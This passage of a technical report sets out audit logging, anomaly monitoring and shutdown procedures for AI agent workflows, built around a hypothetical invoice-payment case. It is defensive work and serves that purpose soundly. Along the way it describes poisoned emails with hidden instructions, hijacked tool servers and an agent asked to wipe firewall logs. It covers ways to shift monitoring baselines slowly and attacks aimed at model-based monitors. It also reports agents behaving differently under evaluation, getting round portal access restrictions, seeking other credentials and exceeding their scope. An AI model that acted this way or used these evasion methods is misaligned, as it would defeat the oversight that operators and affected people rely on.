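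OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for executing a tool. The only field it always requires is the name of the operation, which is "execute_tool". It also requires an error type if the call fails. It recommends the tool's name and, where available, the tool's description, its type and an identifier for the call. The call's arguments and result are "opt-in", meaning software should leave them out unless the operator switches them on.

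With the default settings, the manufacturer would learn that `create_draft` ran at 09:03:05 and how long it took, but not the supplier, the order or the amount. The project omits this content because it is often large and sensitive. This default is reasonable for finding out why an agent is slow, but an auditor needs the content or at least a reference to it. The fields for tool execution also have no place for the user, the policy decision or the side effect, so the company has to add its own fields.

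An audit log has to keep every record. Performance monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, because one in ten is enough to estimate an average delay, but at that rate the record of a disputed payment would have a nine-in-ten chance of being missing.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing and are labeled "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of the five versions before the move, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Field names also differ between products. The official name for a tool's arguments is `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, but the documentation of Axiom, a monitoring company, gives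 `gen_ai.tool.arguments`, so a search for one name would miss every record stored under the other.

The manufacturer can still accept OpenTelemetry data rather than invent a private format. It can translate the data into its own stable field names before storing it, and record which version of the conventions the data used. This takes continuing work. According to a November 2026 OpenTelemetry post, the work for each AI framework includes mapping its operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes.

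### A wrong payment with and without the full log

On Wednesday 2 December, Alder Paper delivers two-thirds of the £3,600 order 7745 and sends an invoice for £2,400. The workflow drafts a payment for the full £3,600. The amount doesn't exceed the order and the bank account is the one on file, so the policy allows the draft. The clerk sees a draft that matches the order and releases it. On 8 December, Alder Paper's bookkeeper calls to report an overpayment of £1,200.

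Suppose the manufacturer keeps only final outputs:

```
2026-12-02  draft=20419  supplier=2204  order=7745  amount=3600
```

The email is still in the mailbox and shows £2,400, so the supplier made no mistake. The mail tool may have misread the attachment, the model may have used the wrong figure, or someone may have edited the draft before it was released. Each needs a different fix. The engineers could run the email through the workflow again, but models can give different answers to the same input, so they would learn little about the first run if the second drafted £2,400. They also can't tell which other payments to check, so somebody has to compare every recent payment with its invoice by hand.

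With the full log, the same search starts from three records, shortened here:

```
run 8907  step 1  read_mail     email=55102
                  result: order 7745, invoice total 2400
run 8907  step 2  read_record   order=7745
                  result: order total 3600, unpaid 3600, open
run 8907  step 3  create_draft  order=7745  amount=3600
                  policy: allow   side effect: draft 20419 added
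```

The model used the order's total instead of the invoice's. The mail tool correctly read the invoice total, and the model received that £2,400 in step 1. It received the order total of £3,600 in step 2, then submitted £3,600 in step 3. The database added the draft with that amount, so nobody edited it afterwards.

The records don't show why it did so, but they narrow the search. All three contain prompt revision 14, which an engineer introduced on Friday 27 November to make the model use the purchase order when an invoice is hard to read. The engineers search the log for drafts that match the order's total but differ from the invoice's. They find nine among the roughly 420 runs since the change and none among the 420 before it. This is good evidence that the new instruction caused the error, though not proof, since more part-deliveries might have arrived that week. They restore revision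 13, recover the nine overpayments and add a rule that compares each draft with the invoice total.

Most of the evidence came from the two steps that only read data. A company that logged just the calls that change something would have recorded only step 3, which adds little to the final output.

### Evidence that nobody changed the log

If a payment leads to a dispute, the other side may ask how the manufacturer can show that it hasn't edited the records. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in a chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

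```
h_i = H( h_(i-1) followed by r_i )
```

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is the value stored beside it, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h_0.

A toy function, H, shows the effect. Each record is a single amount in pounds. Starting from 0, H multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits. Record 1 gives 310, so record 2, for £95, gives 7 × 310 + 95 = 2,265, which becomes 265. Now suppose someone changes record 3 from £640 to £940.

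| Record | Original amount | Stored value | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £310 | 310 | 310 |
| 2 | £95 | 265 | 265 |
| 3 | £640 | 495 | 795 |
| 4 | £780 | 245 | 345 |
| 5 | £150 | 865 | 565 |

A checker who recalculates the chain gets 795 for record 3, but the log has 495. If the forger replaces that stored value as well, the mismatch moves to record 4, and so on to the end of the log. Forging a record undetected is easy with the toy function, because changing £640 to £1,640 would leave every value the same. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

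A hash chain doesn't prevent changes. Someone who controls the whole log can alter a record and recalculate every value after it, and the forged log would then end in 565 and pass the check. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If an intruder deletes records 4 and 5, the remaining three still form a valid chain.

The usual remedy for both is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest record number and value that the company regularly sends somewhere the log's operators can't change, such as an outside auditor or a public append-only register. If the auditor holds "record 5, value 865", neither the forged log nor the shortened one will match. Records written since the last checkpoint remain exposed, up to about 2,100 of them with hourly checkpoints and 50,000 calls a day.

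A digital signature on each record adds protection against an intruder who can write to the database but doesn't have the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu use both a chain and signatures in their product, but they concede that an operator with access to the database and the key could rewrite the records and sign them again. Anyone with an earlier export would have evidence of the change, so they let customers check exported records with a separate program that doesn't involve the vendor's systems. They also found that a set of records can be incomplete even if every record in it is valid, so an export has to state which period it covers and whether anything is missing.

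Someone has to run these checks and make sure they work. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready", because the status depended on there being no failures. The manufacturer could guard against this by giving its checker a deliberately altered copy of the log every week and raising an alarm if the copy passes.

A chain can't correct a record that was false when the software wrote it. If an attacker controls the tool server and reports a draft of £2,400 while creating one for £3,600, the chain will preserve the false amount. Only a separate source, such as the database's own log or the bank statement, can expose it. Signatures have a similar limit. Surapani and colleagues argue that it is possible to prove that the holder of a key signed something, but that proving a person understood and intended the particular result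 remains an open problem.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

The joint guidance advises against letting agents write to logs and illustrates the risk with a scenario. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad permission to write files. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A hash chain on those logs would at best have shown that records were missing.

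The manufacturer can prevent this with the controls it already has. The gateway writes the log under its own identity, into a store that allows new records but no changes to existing ones. The invoice workflow's account has no permissions on that store. The workflow's calls still affect what the log contains, but the workflow can't edit or omit a record.

The rule conflicts with the way companies often collect OpenTelemetry data. Tools often run inside the application, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to record tool calls in the same code. An intruder who takes over the application can make it stop reporting or send false records. Spans from inside the application are fine for diagnosing faults, but records meant as evidence should come from the gateway, the tool server and the database.

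Writing the record first also slows the workflow, because the gateway has to store the decision safely before the call proceeds. Chaining the records adds a queue, because each one needs the value of the one before it. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest storing the record at once, letting the call go ahead, and signing the record shortly afterwards. They call this a security decision, because someone could alter the record unnoticed before it is signed. A delay of a few seconds in signing seems acceptable for drafts that a clerk will release hours later.

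### How much the log takes up

Suppose a company runs 200 workflows that each make 250 tool calls a day, or 50,000 a day in total. It keeps the records for 180 days, about the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

| Size of each record | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB (the fields above, with references to longer content) | 200 MB | 36 GB |
| 40 KB (the same fields with emails, documents and results in full) | 2 GB | 360 GB |

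Even the larger total would fit on a laptop's disk. The manufacturer's invoice workflow, with about 3,600 calls a month, would need less than 1 GB for six months of full records. Storage needs alone are a poor reason for a company of this size to keep only final outputs.

Log volume becomes a problem when agents work through long tasks, because the host sends the model the whole history at each step. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 2 KB of text, storing the model's whole input at every step takes 420 KB (2 + 4 + ... + 40), while storing each new piece once takes 40 KB. The logging system can store each piece once by saving it under its hash and listing the hashes in the record. This is one way to follow the joint guidance's advice on storage-efficient logging. Too many small pieces also make a log hard to use. Greptime notes that recording every message as a separate event filled long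 conversations with entries that were hard to search and connect.

All the logs that an investigation needs should be kept for the same length of time. If the gateway keeps its records for 180 days but the tool server deletes its own after 30, an investigator looking into a supplier's complaint after three months will have only the gateway's records.

### Privacy and secrets

A complete log duplicates the company data that the workflow reads. If the support workflow opens 85,000 customer records over a year and the log stores every result, the log ends up holding most of the customer database. Engineers who were never allowed to open that database may be able to search the log. The log can also store passwords pasted into emails and documents. Surapani and colleagues describe complete logs as high-value targets for this reason.

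The strongest argument for logging tool calls in full is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. In the overpayment, the decisive evidence was a number in the result of an ordinary lookup. The argument against it is that a leaked log could do more harm than most of the errors it helps to explain. A support workflow that answers questions about delivery times needs far less evidence than one that grants refunds.

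Redaction removes sensitive values before the software writes the record. It works well for fields with a known meaning, so the log can drop access tokens and keep only three digits of a bank account number. It works badly on free text, where a filter that looks for passwords will miss some and remove harmless words that resemble them. It also destroys evidence, because if the filter deletes an attacker's hidden line in an email, the company can't learn what the attacker wanted.

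When Oswal and Cadeddu's system doesn't recognise an action, it stores the names of the parameters but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. It also keeps one row for each type of unrecognised action instead of one for each attempt, since an agent that is refused may retry until it fills the table. This record is enough to show an operator that a rule is missing, but it would not be enough to investigate the hidden line in Alder Paper's email, where the key detail was the competitor's number.

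A company can keep the content in separate encrypted storage and put only a reference to it in the main log. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, because the company can then set different access rules for each store. For example, an engineer could search the 4 KB records freely but would need a second person's approval to open an email. However, anyone who obtains the keys can still read the content.

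This arrangement also resolves a conflict between hash chains and deletion. A customer may have the right to have personal data erased, but removing it from record 3 would break the chain from there on. When the record holds only a reference and a hash, the company can delete the content, or the key that decrypts it, and the chain can still be verified.

A hash stored without the content can later prove that a document is the one the model read. If Alder Paper produces an email that says £3,600, the manufacturer can compare the email's hash with the one in the log. But the hash is useless once nobody has the original, and a plain hash does not hide short values well. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays out of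 the log.

Surapani and colleagues suggest capturing full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Applying this to each call separately would have discarded the lookup that explained the overpayment, because reading an order is a low-risk action. It works better applied to whole runs. The host can hold the full content of each run for a day, then keep it if the run changed something or had a call refused, and otherwise reduce it to the short records. This would keep the full content of nearly every invoice run, but almost none from a workflow that answers general questions.

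### Tools outside the company's monitoring

The joint guidance warns that tools may operate outside an agentic system's monitoring boundary. Suppose the manufacturer uses an outside service to turn scanned invoices into text. The manufacturer's log can show which file it sent and what text came back, but not whether the service kept a copy or passed the file to a subcontractor. A compromised agent could also use such a tool to send data out, for instance by hiding customer names in a file it submits for conversion.

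Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, so those calls never pass through the customer's gateway. An agent's built-in tools for commands and files can bypass the gateway too, as Kodathala found when he tested his own. The manufacturer can switch these tools off or, where it needs them, collect the provider's record of each call and label it as the provider's account.

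Shared identifiers help when the outside company cooperates. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol let a caller pass its trace identifier to the tool server, so the two companies can match their records later. Wang cautions that not every implementation of the protocol follows the conventions, and the outside company still has to keep its records and be willing to share them. Surapani and colleagues list reconstructing a chain of authority across organisations as an unsolved problem, because each organisation verifies only its own part.

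A customer can ask for more in the contract, such as a signed receipt for every call that changes something, with the time, the caller's identifier and the effect. The customer can also check effects separately. If the support workflow asks a courier's tool to redirect a parcel, ordinary code can look up the parcel's address an hour later and add it to the record. If the customer can get neither a receipt nor a separate check, the side-effect field should read "unconfirmed", so that an investigator doesn't mistake the tool's reply for proof.

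## Performance signals, alerts and shutting a workflow down

An attack can succeed without violating any of the earlier controls. Suppose an intruder takes over the manufacturer's finance tool server and makes it copy each purchase order to a machine abroad. The invoice workflow still presents its own identity, reads only the records of the supplier named in its token and leaves a normal log. The only visible change may be that a lookup takes 900 milliseconds instead of 400. Because of cases like this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat unusual performance as a possible sign of compromise, which is why it belongs in a security baseline. Most slow lookups have an ordinary cause, though, so the hard part is deciding when to act.

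### Signals, records and tests

A performance signal is a number calculated over many calls or runs, such as the share of calls that failed in the past hour, whereas a log record covers a single call. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that the OpenTelemetry conventions treat token usage and duration as metrics, separate from the spans for tool calls. (These tokens are the fragments of text that model providers charge for, not access tokens.) An investigator needs the log record to find out which workflow drafted payment 20388. A rise in failed calls from 1% to 4% is visible only in the performance signal, because each failure looks ordinary by itself.

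A test before release runs one version of the workflow on cases whose right answers the engineers already know. Performance signals cover whatever suppliers send after release. They may also catch behaviour that tests miss, since the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may act differently while being evaluated. If the workflow gets an invoice wrong in December, engineers can add it to the test cases for January's version.

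### Eight signals and what can move them

| Signal | How to compute it | Innocent cause of a change | Hostile cause of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Correct results ÷ results that someone checked | A supplier changes its invoice layout | Hidden text alters the amounts |
| Tool-error rate | Failed calls ÷ calls that ran | Database maintenance | An intruder probes a tool with malformed inputs |
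| Refused calls | Calls the policy blocked ÷ calls the model proposed | Two suppliers merge | Hidden text sends the model after other suppliers' records |
| Calls per run | Tool calls in each run, as a median and a maximum | One invoice covers 30 orders | An attacker makes the model collect records one by one |
| Cost | Tokens × price, plus tool fees, for each run | A long contract arrives with the bill | A sponge attack |
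| Latency | Time from request to result, as a median and for the slowest 5% | The model provider is busy | A hijacked tool server relays data elsewhere |
| New destinations | Hosts, recipients or accounts missing from the approved list | A tool vendor changes its web address | Data leaves for the attacker's server |
| Change after an update | Each signal above on the same cases, before and after | The new model checks its work more often | Someone has slipped a harmful line into the prompt |

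A sponge attack feeds a system inputs designed to use up its computing power, memory or paid calls. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. These limits cap the bill whether or not an attack caused the heavy use.

Task success takes the most work to measure because somebody has to establish the right answer. It is also the only signal in the table that would have changed noticeably when the workflow overpaid Alder Paper and eight others. Those runs made the usual calls at the usual speed, and the policy blocked nothing. If a clerk had checked 50 random drafts out of the 420 since the prompt change, they would have had about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the nine wrong ones. The rule the engineers added afterwards would catch all nine, but random checks can find errors nobody has anticipated.

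*BekchiAI* (2026) presents a monitoring platform for agents that flags new destinations. The platform builds a set of trusted hosts from the run's plan and an allow-list, then labels every other host "ungrounded". If an ungrounded name is within two single-character edits of a trusted one, as `alderpapers.example` is of `alderpaper.example`, the platform marks it as a likely impostor. It also compares the tools in the plan with the tools the agent called. A missing call can matter as much as an extra one, for instance when a run drafts a payment without looking up the order. The method is weaker if untrusted text can influence the plan, because an attacker's host could then count as trusted. For a workflow with a fixed task, engineers should write the list of trusted hosts themselves.

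This signal has worked in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour. The same article reports that an OpenAI agent got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and that nobody notified Services Australia until 10 September.

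### A normal range for one workflow

To set a range, the company takes several weeks of runs it has good reason to think were clean and finds the values that cover nearly all of them. If 1,190 of last month's 1,200 invoice runs made between three and six calls, a run with 15 is worth checking, but 15 might be routine for a support workflow tracing a lost parcel. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends learning a separate baseline for each deployment, covering its mix of tools, call rates, arguments and cost.

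When two workflows share an identity, the range covers their combined calls and can hide a change in one of them. The invoice workflow makes about 180 calls on a working day. Suppose the support workflow queries the database every six seconds around the clock, which is 14,400 calls a day, and a poisoned email causes 200 extra lookups in the invoice workflow. If the invoice workflow has its own identity, its total rises from 180 to 380. Under a shared account, the total rises only 1.4%, from 14,580 to 14,780, which is well within an ordinary day's variation.

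A new model changes what counts as normal activity. If it makes five to nine calls per invoice because it double-checks its work, the old alert range will trigger alerts all week, and the staff will probably mute them. An attack that week would then go unnoticed. The engineers can avoid this by running the new model on last month's invoices in a test copy of the workflow, recording its range, and switching the model and the alert range at the same time. Fixed rules on suppliers and amounts stay in force because they don't depend on what is usual. A company can't prepare this way if it lets its provider switch models without notice.

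Some monitoring products update the normal range continuously. This saves work, but an attacker who adds a few lookups each week can gradually shift the range and avoid an alert. Keeping the range from the workflow's last approval as a fixed reference makes this drift visible.

Checking many ranges also produces false alarms. A company that checks six signals every hour for each of 200 workflows makes 28,800 comparisons a day. If each range covers 99% of normal hours, about 288 of those comparisons will raise an alert on a day when nothing is wrong.

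### Why most alerts are false

A detector that examines each call doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose the 200 workflows make 50,000 calls a day, of which 5 are malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

```
real alerts         5 x 0.95   =    4.75
false alerts   49,995 x 0.005  =  249.98
share real       4.75 / 254.73 =    1.9%
```

The security team gets about 255 alerts a day, and about 5 of them are real attacks. At ten minutes each, the alerts take more than 42 hours to review, a full day's work for more than five people. Reviewers who find so few real attacks will soon start closing alerts unread, much as clerks learn to click "allow".

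Catching every malicious call instead of 95% would add one real alert every four days. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would remove 225 false alerts a day. When attacks are rare, the false-flag rate matters far more than the catch rate, so it is the more useful figure to request from a vendor.

Two common ways to reduce false alerts are to raise an alert only when a second signal agrees and to judge whole runs instead of single calls. The table assumes that the second signal catches 90% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. For runs, it assumes 5,000 runs a day with ten calls each, and a malicious call in five of those runs. It also assumes that the detector is as accurate on runs as the first detector was on calls.

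| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call alone | 255 | 4.75 | 2% |
| Second signal must agree | 9 | 4.3 | 46% |
| Whole runs | 30 | 4.75 | 16% |

With the second signal, the company misses about five malicious calls a week instead of two. The reduction in false alerts depends on the two signals making their mistakes independently. Calls per run and cost would often flag the same harmless runs, because an invoice covering 30 orders would raise both. If the second signal flagged 40% of the first one's false alerts instead of 2%, about 100 would remain. Refused calls and new destinations would be a better pair, because an unusually long invoice is unlikely to raise both.

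Judging whole runs helps only if the detector evaluates each run's calls together. If the company instead groups the alerts and flags any run with at least one suspicious call, each harmless run of ten calls has a 4.9% chance of being flagged. That produces 244 false alerts a day, hardly fewer than before.

A third option is a signal that harmless activity almost never triggers. According to the National Law Review, the October 2026 practices of three US agencies suggest placing "canaries" to catch agents that have escaped their intended boundaries. At the manufacturer, a canary could be a fake supplier record that no task needs. If harmless runs touched it once in 100,000 calls, it would cause one false alert every two days, few enough to shut the workflow down automatically at each alert. But it would not catch an attacker who goes straight for Alder Paper's records.

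### Evidence from agents' traces

Published results from detectors running on live agents are scarce. *ADR* (2026) reports on one used in a company, where two automatic stages select sessions for human review. Analysts labelled 34% of the resulting alerts as true and 49% as false. The other 17% were correct detections of activity that turned out to be harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers.

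One real alert in three is much better than one in 54. However, the most frequent true finding was an exposed credential, and leaks of secrets and data were relatively common in that company, while other attacks were extremely rare. A team looking only for hijacked workflows should expect a smaller share of its alerts to be real. The false alerts came largely from sessions with a lot of material, such as an agent analysing a large codebase, and many were cautious referrals that analysts then cleared. The percentages cover only the sessions that reached a person, so they don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

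Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested what information a detector needs to spot attacks. The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks such as managing calendars and files, and contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, outputs or both. The score was the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.64 when it had only the tools' names, a hash of their inputs and the length of their results. It scored 0.89 with the text of the inputs and results, and a simpler method using the same text scored 0.975.

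OpenTelemetry's default settings don't record tool-call arguments or results, so a company that keeps those defaults has roughly the information that scored 0.64.

Zavrak also found that the score without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, because the detector had memorised which tools go with which task. A vendor's high score may come from the same overlap. Attacked sessions made up 86% of Zavrak's data, compared with one call in 10,000 in the example above. When attacks are that rare, a detector with a good ranking score can still raise too many false alerts to handle. The harmless sessions came from eight models and the attacked ones from a single model, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model. It also works only once a session has ended, so it can help an investigation but can't block a payment. An earlier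 detector that Zavrak cites, built on 35,000 synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless ones. At 5,000 runs a day, that would mean more than 3,300 false alerts daily.

*TraceAegis* (2025) is closer to what an invoice workflow needs, because it flags runs whose calls break the expected order or don't make sense together. It was tested on a purpose-built benchmark and on traces from staged attacks at a technology company, so the results don't show how well it would work on ordinary traffic.

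Any detector that uses a language model to read runs will also read the poisoned invoice. According to the National Law Review, the October practices advise operators to assume that the material they monitor may contain an attack on the monitor. For a single repetitive workflow, the evidence favours fixed rules to block calls, plus a few simple signals for people to review, with a trained detector as an extra.

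### Responding to an alert

The October document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. Some of the advice, such as preserving the model's weights, is of little use to a manufacturer that rents its model, but the steps for containing an agent are still useful. Because the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, the manufacturer would treat a poisoned invoice as an ordinary cybersecurity incident under NIST's general guide, SP 800-61. NIST plans to update that guide for AI, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

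The response to an alert starts with reducing permissions, which is quick and easy to undo. If an invoice run has six refused lookups when the normal range is zero or one, the policy engine can switch off payment drafts but keep read access. *SoK* describes similar measures, including compulsory human approval and a dry-run mode in which the agent's actions have no effect. If the alert is false, an hour's pause delays about eight invoices. Reducing permissions should be automatic. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. However, only 11% of respondents to a survey cited in PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* said they automatically block an agent that leaves its task.

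An attacker who learns about the automatic pause could send odd invoices to stop the company paying its suppliers. The pause should therefore cover as little as the evidence allows, perhaps only the emails from one sender. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to understand an incident's scope can lead responders to suspend the whole system unnecessarily.

If a person confirms the problem or a canary goes off, the engineers' next step is to revoke the workflow's identity. They also have to replace any other credential the run could have read. Only reducing permissions while the run continues is risky, because the agent may look for another credential, as the one at PocketOS did. NIST, NSA and CISA advise building controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit such gaps.

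Then the engineers stop the process, though that alone would not have stopped a thief with a copied credential. The October practices call for shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents, the National Law Review reports. For the manufacturer, similar agents would include any workflow that uses the same tool server or has read the same email. The practices also call for a shutdown policy that covers monitors that fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A monitor that stops reporting should therefore count as an alert.

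*TrajAD* (2026) proposes a gentler stop, which halts a run before its next step and rolls it back to the step where the anomaly began. This saves work when the model has simply made a mistake, but it doesn't help with a poisoned invoice, because the model would read the same hidden line again.

The company has to preserve the log next. NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection before shutdown. If the gateway writes the log outside the workflow, the log survives a shutdown, but the run's working memory and temporary files disappear with the process. Engineers should freeze the process and copy its state before they delete anything. They should also suspend automatic deletion of the logs and ask the tool vendors and the model provider to do the same. The practices list rejected tool calls as evidence to keep. They also recommend that people verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models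 from a different family than the one involved.

Reversing the effects comes last, since deleting a bad draft also destroys evidence. The side-effect fields in the log list what to undo. Ordinary code or a clerk should reverse them, under a different identity from the workflow's. Unreleased drafts are easy to cancel. Recovering a released payment depends on the bank and the recipient, and nobody can recall a customer list that has been emailed out. The manufacturer can then only tell the customers and meet any legal duty to report, as the practices also advise.

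Before a restart, the practices call for operators to rebuild from verified copies, check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanism work, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. To do this, engineers should run the recorded calls through the new rules, without rerunning the model, and check whether the policy engine refuses them. Someone then has to decide whether to restart, and the practices call for a written record of that decision and the remaining risk.

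## How many organisations have these controls

The manufacturer could check its own two workflows in an afternoon. An engineer would look up which account each one uses, compare the account's permissions with the task, find the record of a recent tool call, and revoke a test credential to see what stops. The best way to measure adoption would be to repeat this inspection in a random sample of organisations and report the share of production workflows that have each control.

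Nobody seems to have published a count of the production AI workflows that have these controls. Most available figures come from surveys in which one employee answers for a whole organisation, and that can give a very different result. Suppose nine small companies each run two workflows, all with separate identities, and a tenth runs 200 workflows, 20 of them with separate identities. All ten can truthfully say they give workflows separate identities, but only 38 of the 218 workflows (17%) have them.

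### The main surveys

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran the most detailed survey. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the full results and discloses that Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire.

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) covers machine identities (the accounts, keys and certificates that belong to software) and includes a few questions on agents. This survey also had sponsors, but Greene's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026) states that they had no role in its design or analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that the survey had over 500 participants.

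The research firm Censuswide collected the answers for *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era*, a report by Semperis, which sells software that protects and restores companies' sign-on systems. Postman, which sells a platform for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), included questions about agents in its annual survey. Pogorelec (2026) describes the results in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running in production*, and ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, an article in Japanese, gives more exact figures.

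| Survey | Who answered | When | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit (Baron) | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Identity and access of AI agents |
| SANS Institute | Over 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States | Published March 2026 | Attacks on identities, including machine identities |
| Semperis | 1,100 IT and security professionals in eight countries | Early 2026 | AI and sign-on systems |
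| Postman (Pogorelec) | 8,953 developers, architects and executives worldwide | Published late 2026 | APIs |

### Separate identities

The Alliance asked how an AI agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
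| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174% because many organisations use more than one arrangement. The 36% could include a company that gives one agent its own identity and runs 20 others on a shared account. At least 43% of organisations use a shared account somewhere, and another 12% don't know. If the unsure respondents chose nothing else, at most 45% of organisations keep all their agents off shared accounts and employees' identities. That share could be as low as 14% if no organisation uses both.

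The most common answer is hard to classify, because a workload identity could belong to one workflow or cover a whole AI platform.

Semperis asked a different question: "Are AI identities registered, authenticated, and authorized in your organization?" Of its respondents, 65% answered yes, 27% answered partially and 6% did not track AI identities at all. The 65% doesn't necessarily contradict the Alliance's 36%, because an organisation can register an account without making it separate. The manufacturer could answer yes to Semperis, since its shared service account is in the company directory and has a password and a list of permissions.

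Semperis also found that 43% of the organisations that track AI identities manage them in a different system from the one they use for people. This is close to 36%, but probably by coincidence, because an agent can have its own entry in the staff directory and a separate system for machines can hold a shared account. The share answering yes to the registration question ranges from 28% to 72% across the countries and industries in the report, though some of those groups may be small and respondents may have understood "registered" in different ways.

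In Postman's survey, about a third of organisations had given every agent its own identity. Another 30.1% let agents use the same credentials as any other program that calls their APIs, and 39.7% had not yet dealt with credentials and identity for agents. Only 25.1% had agents calling APIs in production, so many of those that had done nothing may have had no agent that needed an identity.

Two surveys with a fairly direct question both had results of about a third. Postman's wording is stricter because it covers every agent, but many of the survey's respondents don't manage access for a living.

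### Limits on access

Baron argues that organisations are more confident about agents' access than their controls justify. The clearest support seems to be that 57% are confident that agents have defined identities and properly limited access, while only 22% apply their access rules to agents very consistently. But the 57% includes everyone who was moderately or very confident, while the 22% includes only those who chose the top answer.

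| Question | Top answer only | Top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that agents have defined identities and properly limited access | 17% | 57% |
| Apply access rules to agents consistently | 22% | 54% |

On a like-for-like count, the two questions agree to within five percentage points, so the conflict disappears.

Of the same respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. Since this and the 57% who trusted the limits on their own agents add up to 131%, at least 31% must have given both answers. The two answers are harder to reconcile, though some respondents may have been thinking about other companies' agents when they agreed that agents often have too much access. The wording doesn't make clear whose agents it meant.

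The Alliance's question about how organisations decide an agent's access comes closer to measuring least privilege. Only 18% start from the agent's own permissions. Another 25% use predefined rules or automation logic, which could be as tight as the manufacturer's one-supplier rule or much looser. A further 23% use the permissions of the person making the request, and 11% use a shared account. Access isn't explicitly limited at 4%, and 16% didn't know. An agent that copies a manager's permissions gets all the access the manager has collected over ten years, even if the company calls this a limit.

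Written policies are much more common than real-time checks. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey of IT and security leaders by Delinea, a vendor of access controls. In the survey, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on the data AI tools may use, but about 51% of organisations checked access against policy in real time. Fewer than one in five had noticed their latest case of out-of-scope access while it was happening.

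Estimates of how often agents exceed their limits vary widely. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that agents at about four in ten organisations could reach data that nobody had approved for them. In a survey of 400 IT and security leaders, 67% suspected that agents had already gone beyond their intended scope, according to *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) by Akeyless, which also sells products to address the problem. The second figure may be higher partly because respondents could suspect this without evidence.

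### Credential rotation

Rotation means replacing a credential so that old copies stop working. In the Alliance's survey, 20% of organisations replaced agents' credentials continuously or after each use, 17% did so daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. The largest group, 33%, didn't know how often they did so. Not knowing is almost as bad as never rotating, because the security team can't tell whether a stolen key still works.

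SANS's results look much worse, with only 8% of respondents' organisations rotating more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two surveys counted. SANS included every service account and key, some perhaps ten years old, whereas agents' credentials are new and often come from systems that renew them automatically. The 8% also includes only organisations that rotate most of their credentials that often, while the Alliance asked just about frequency.

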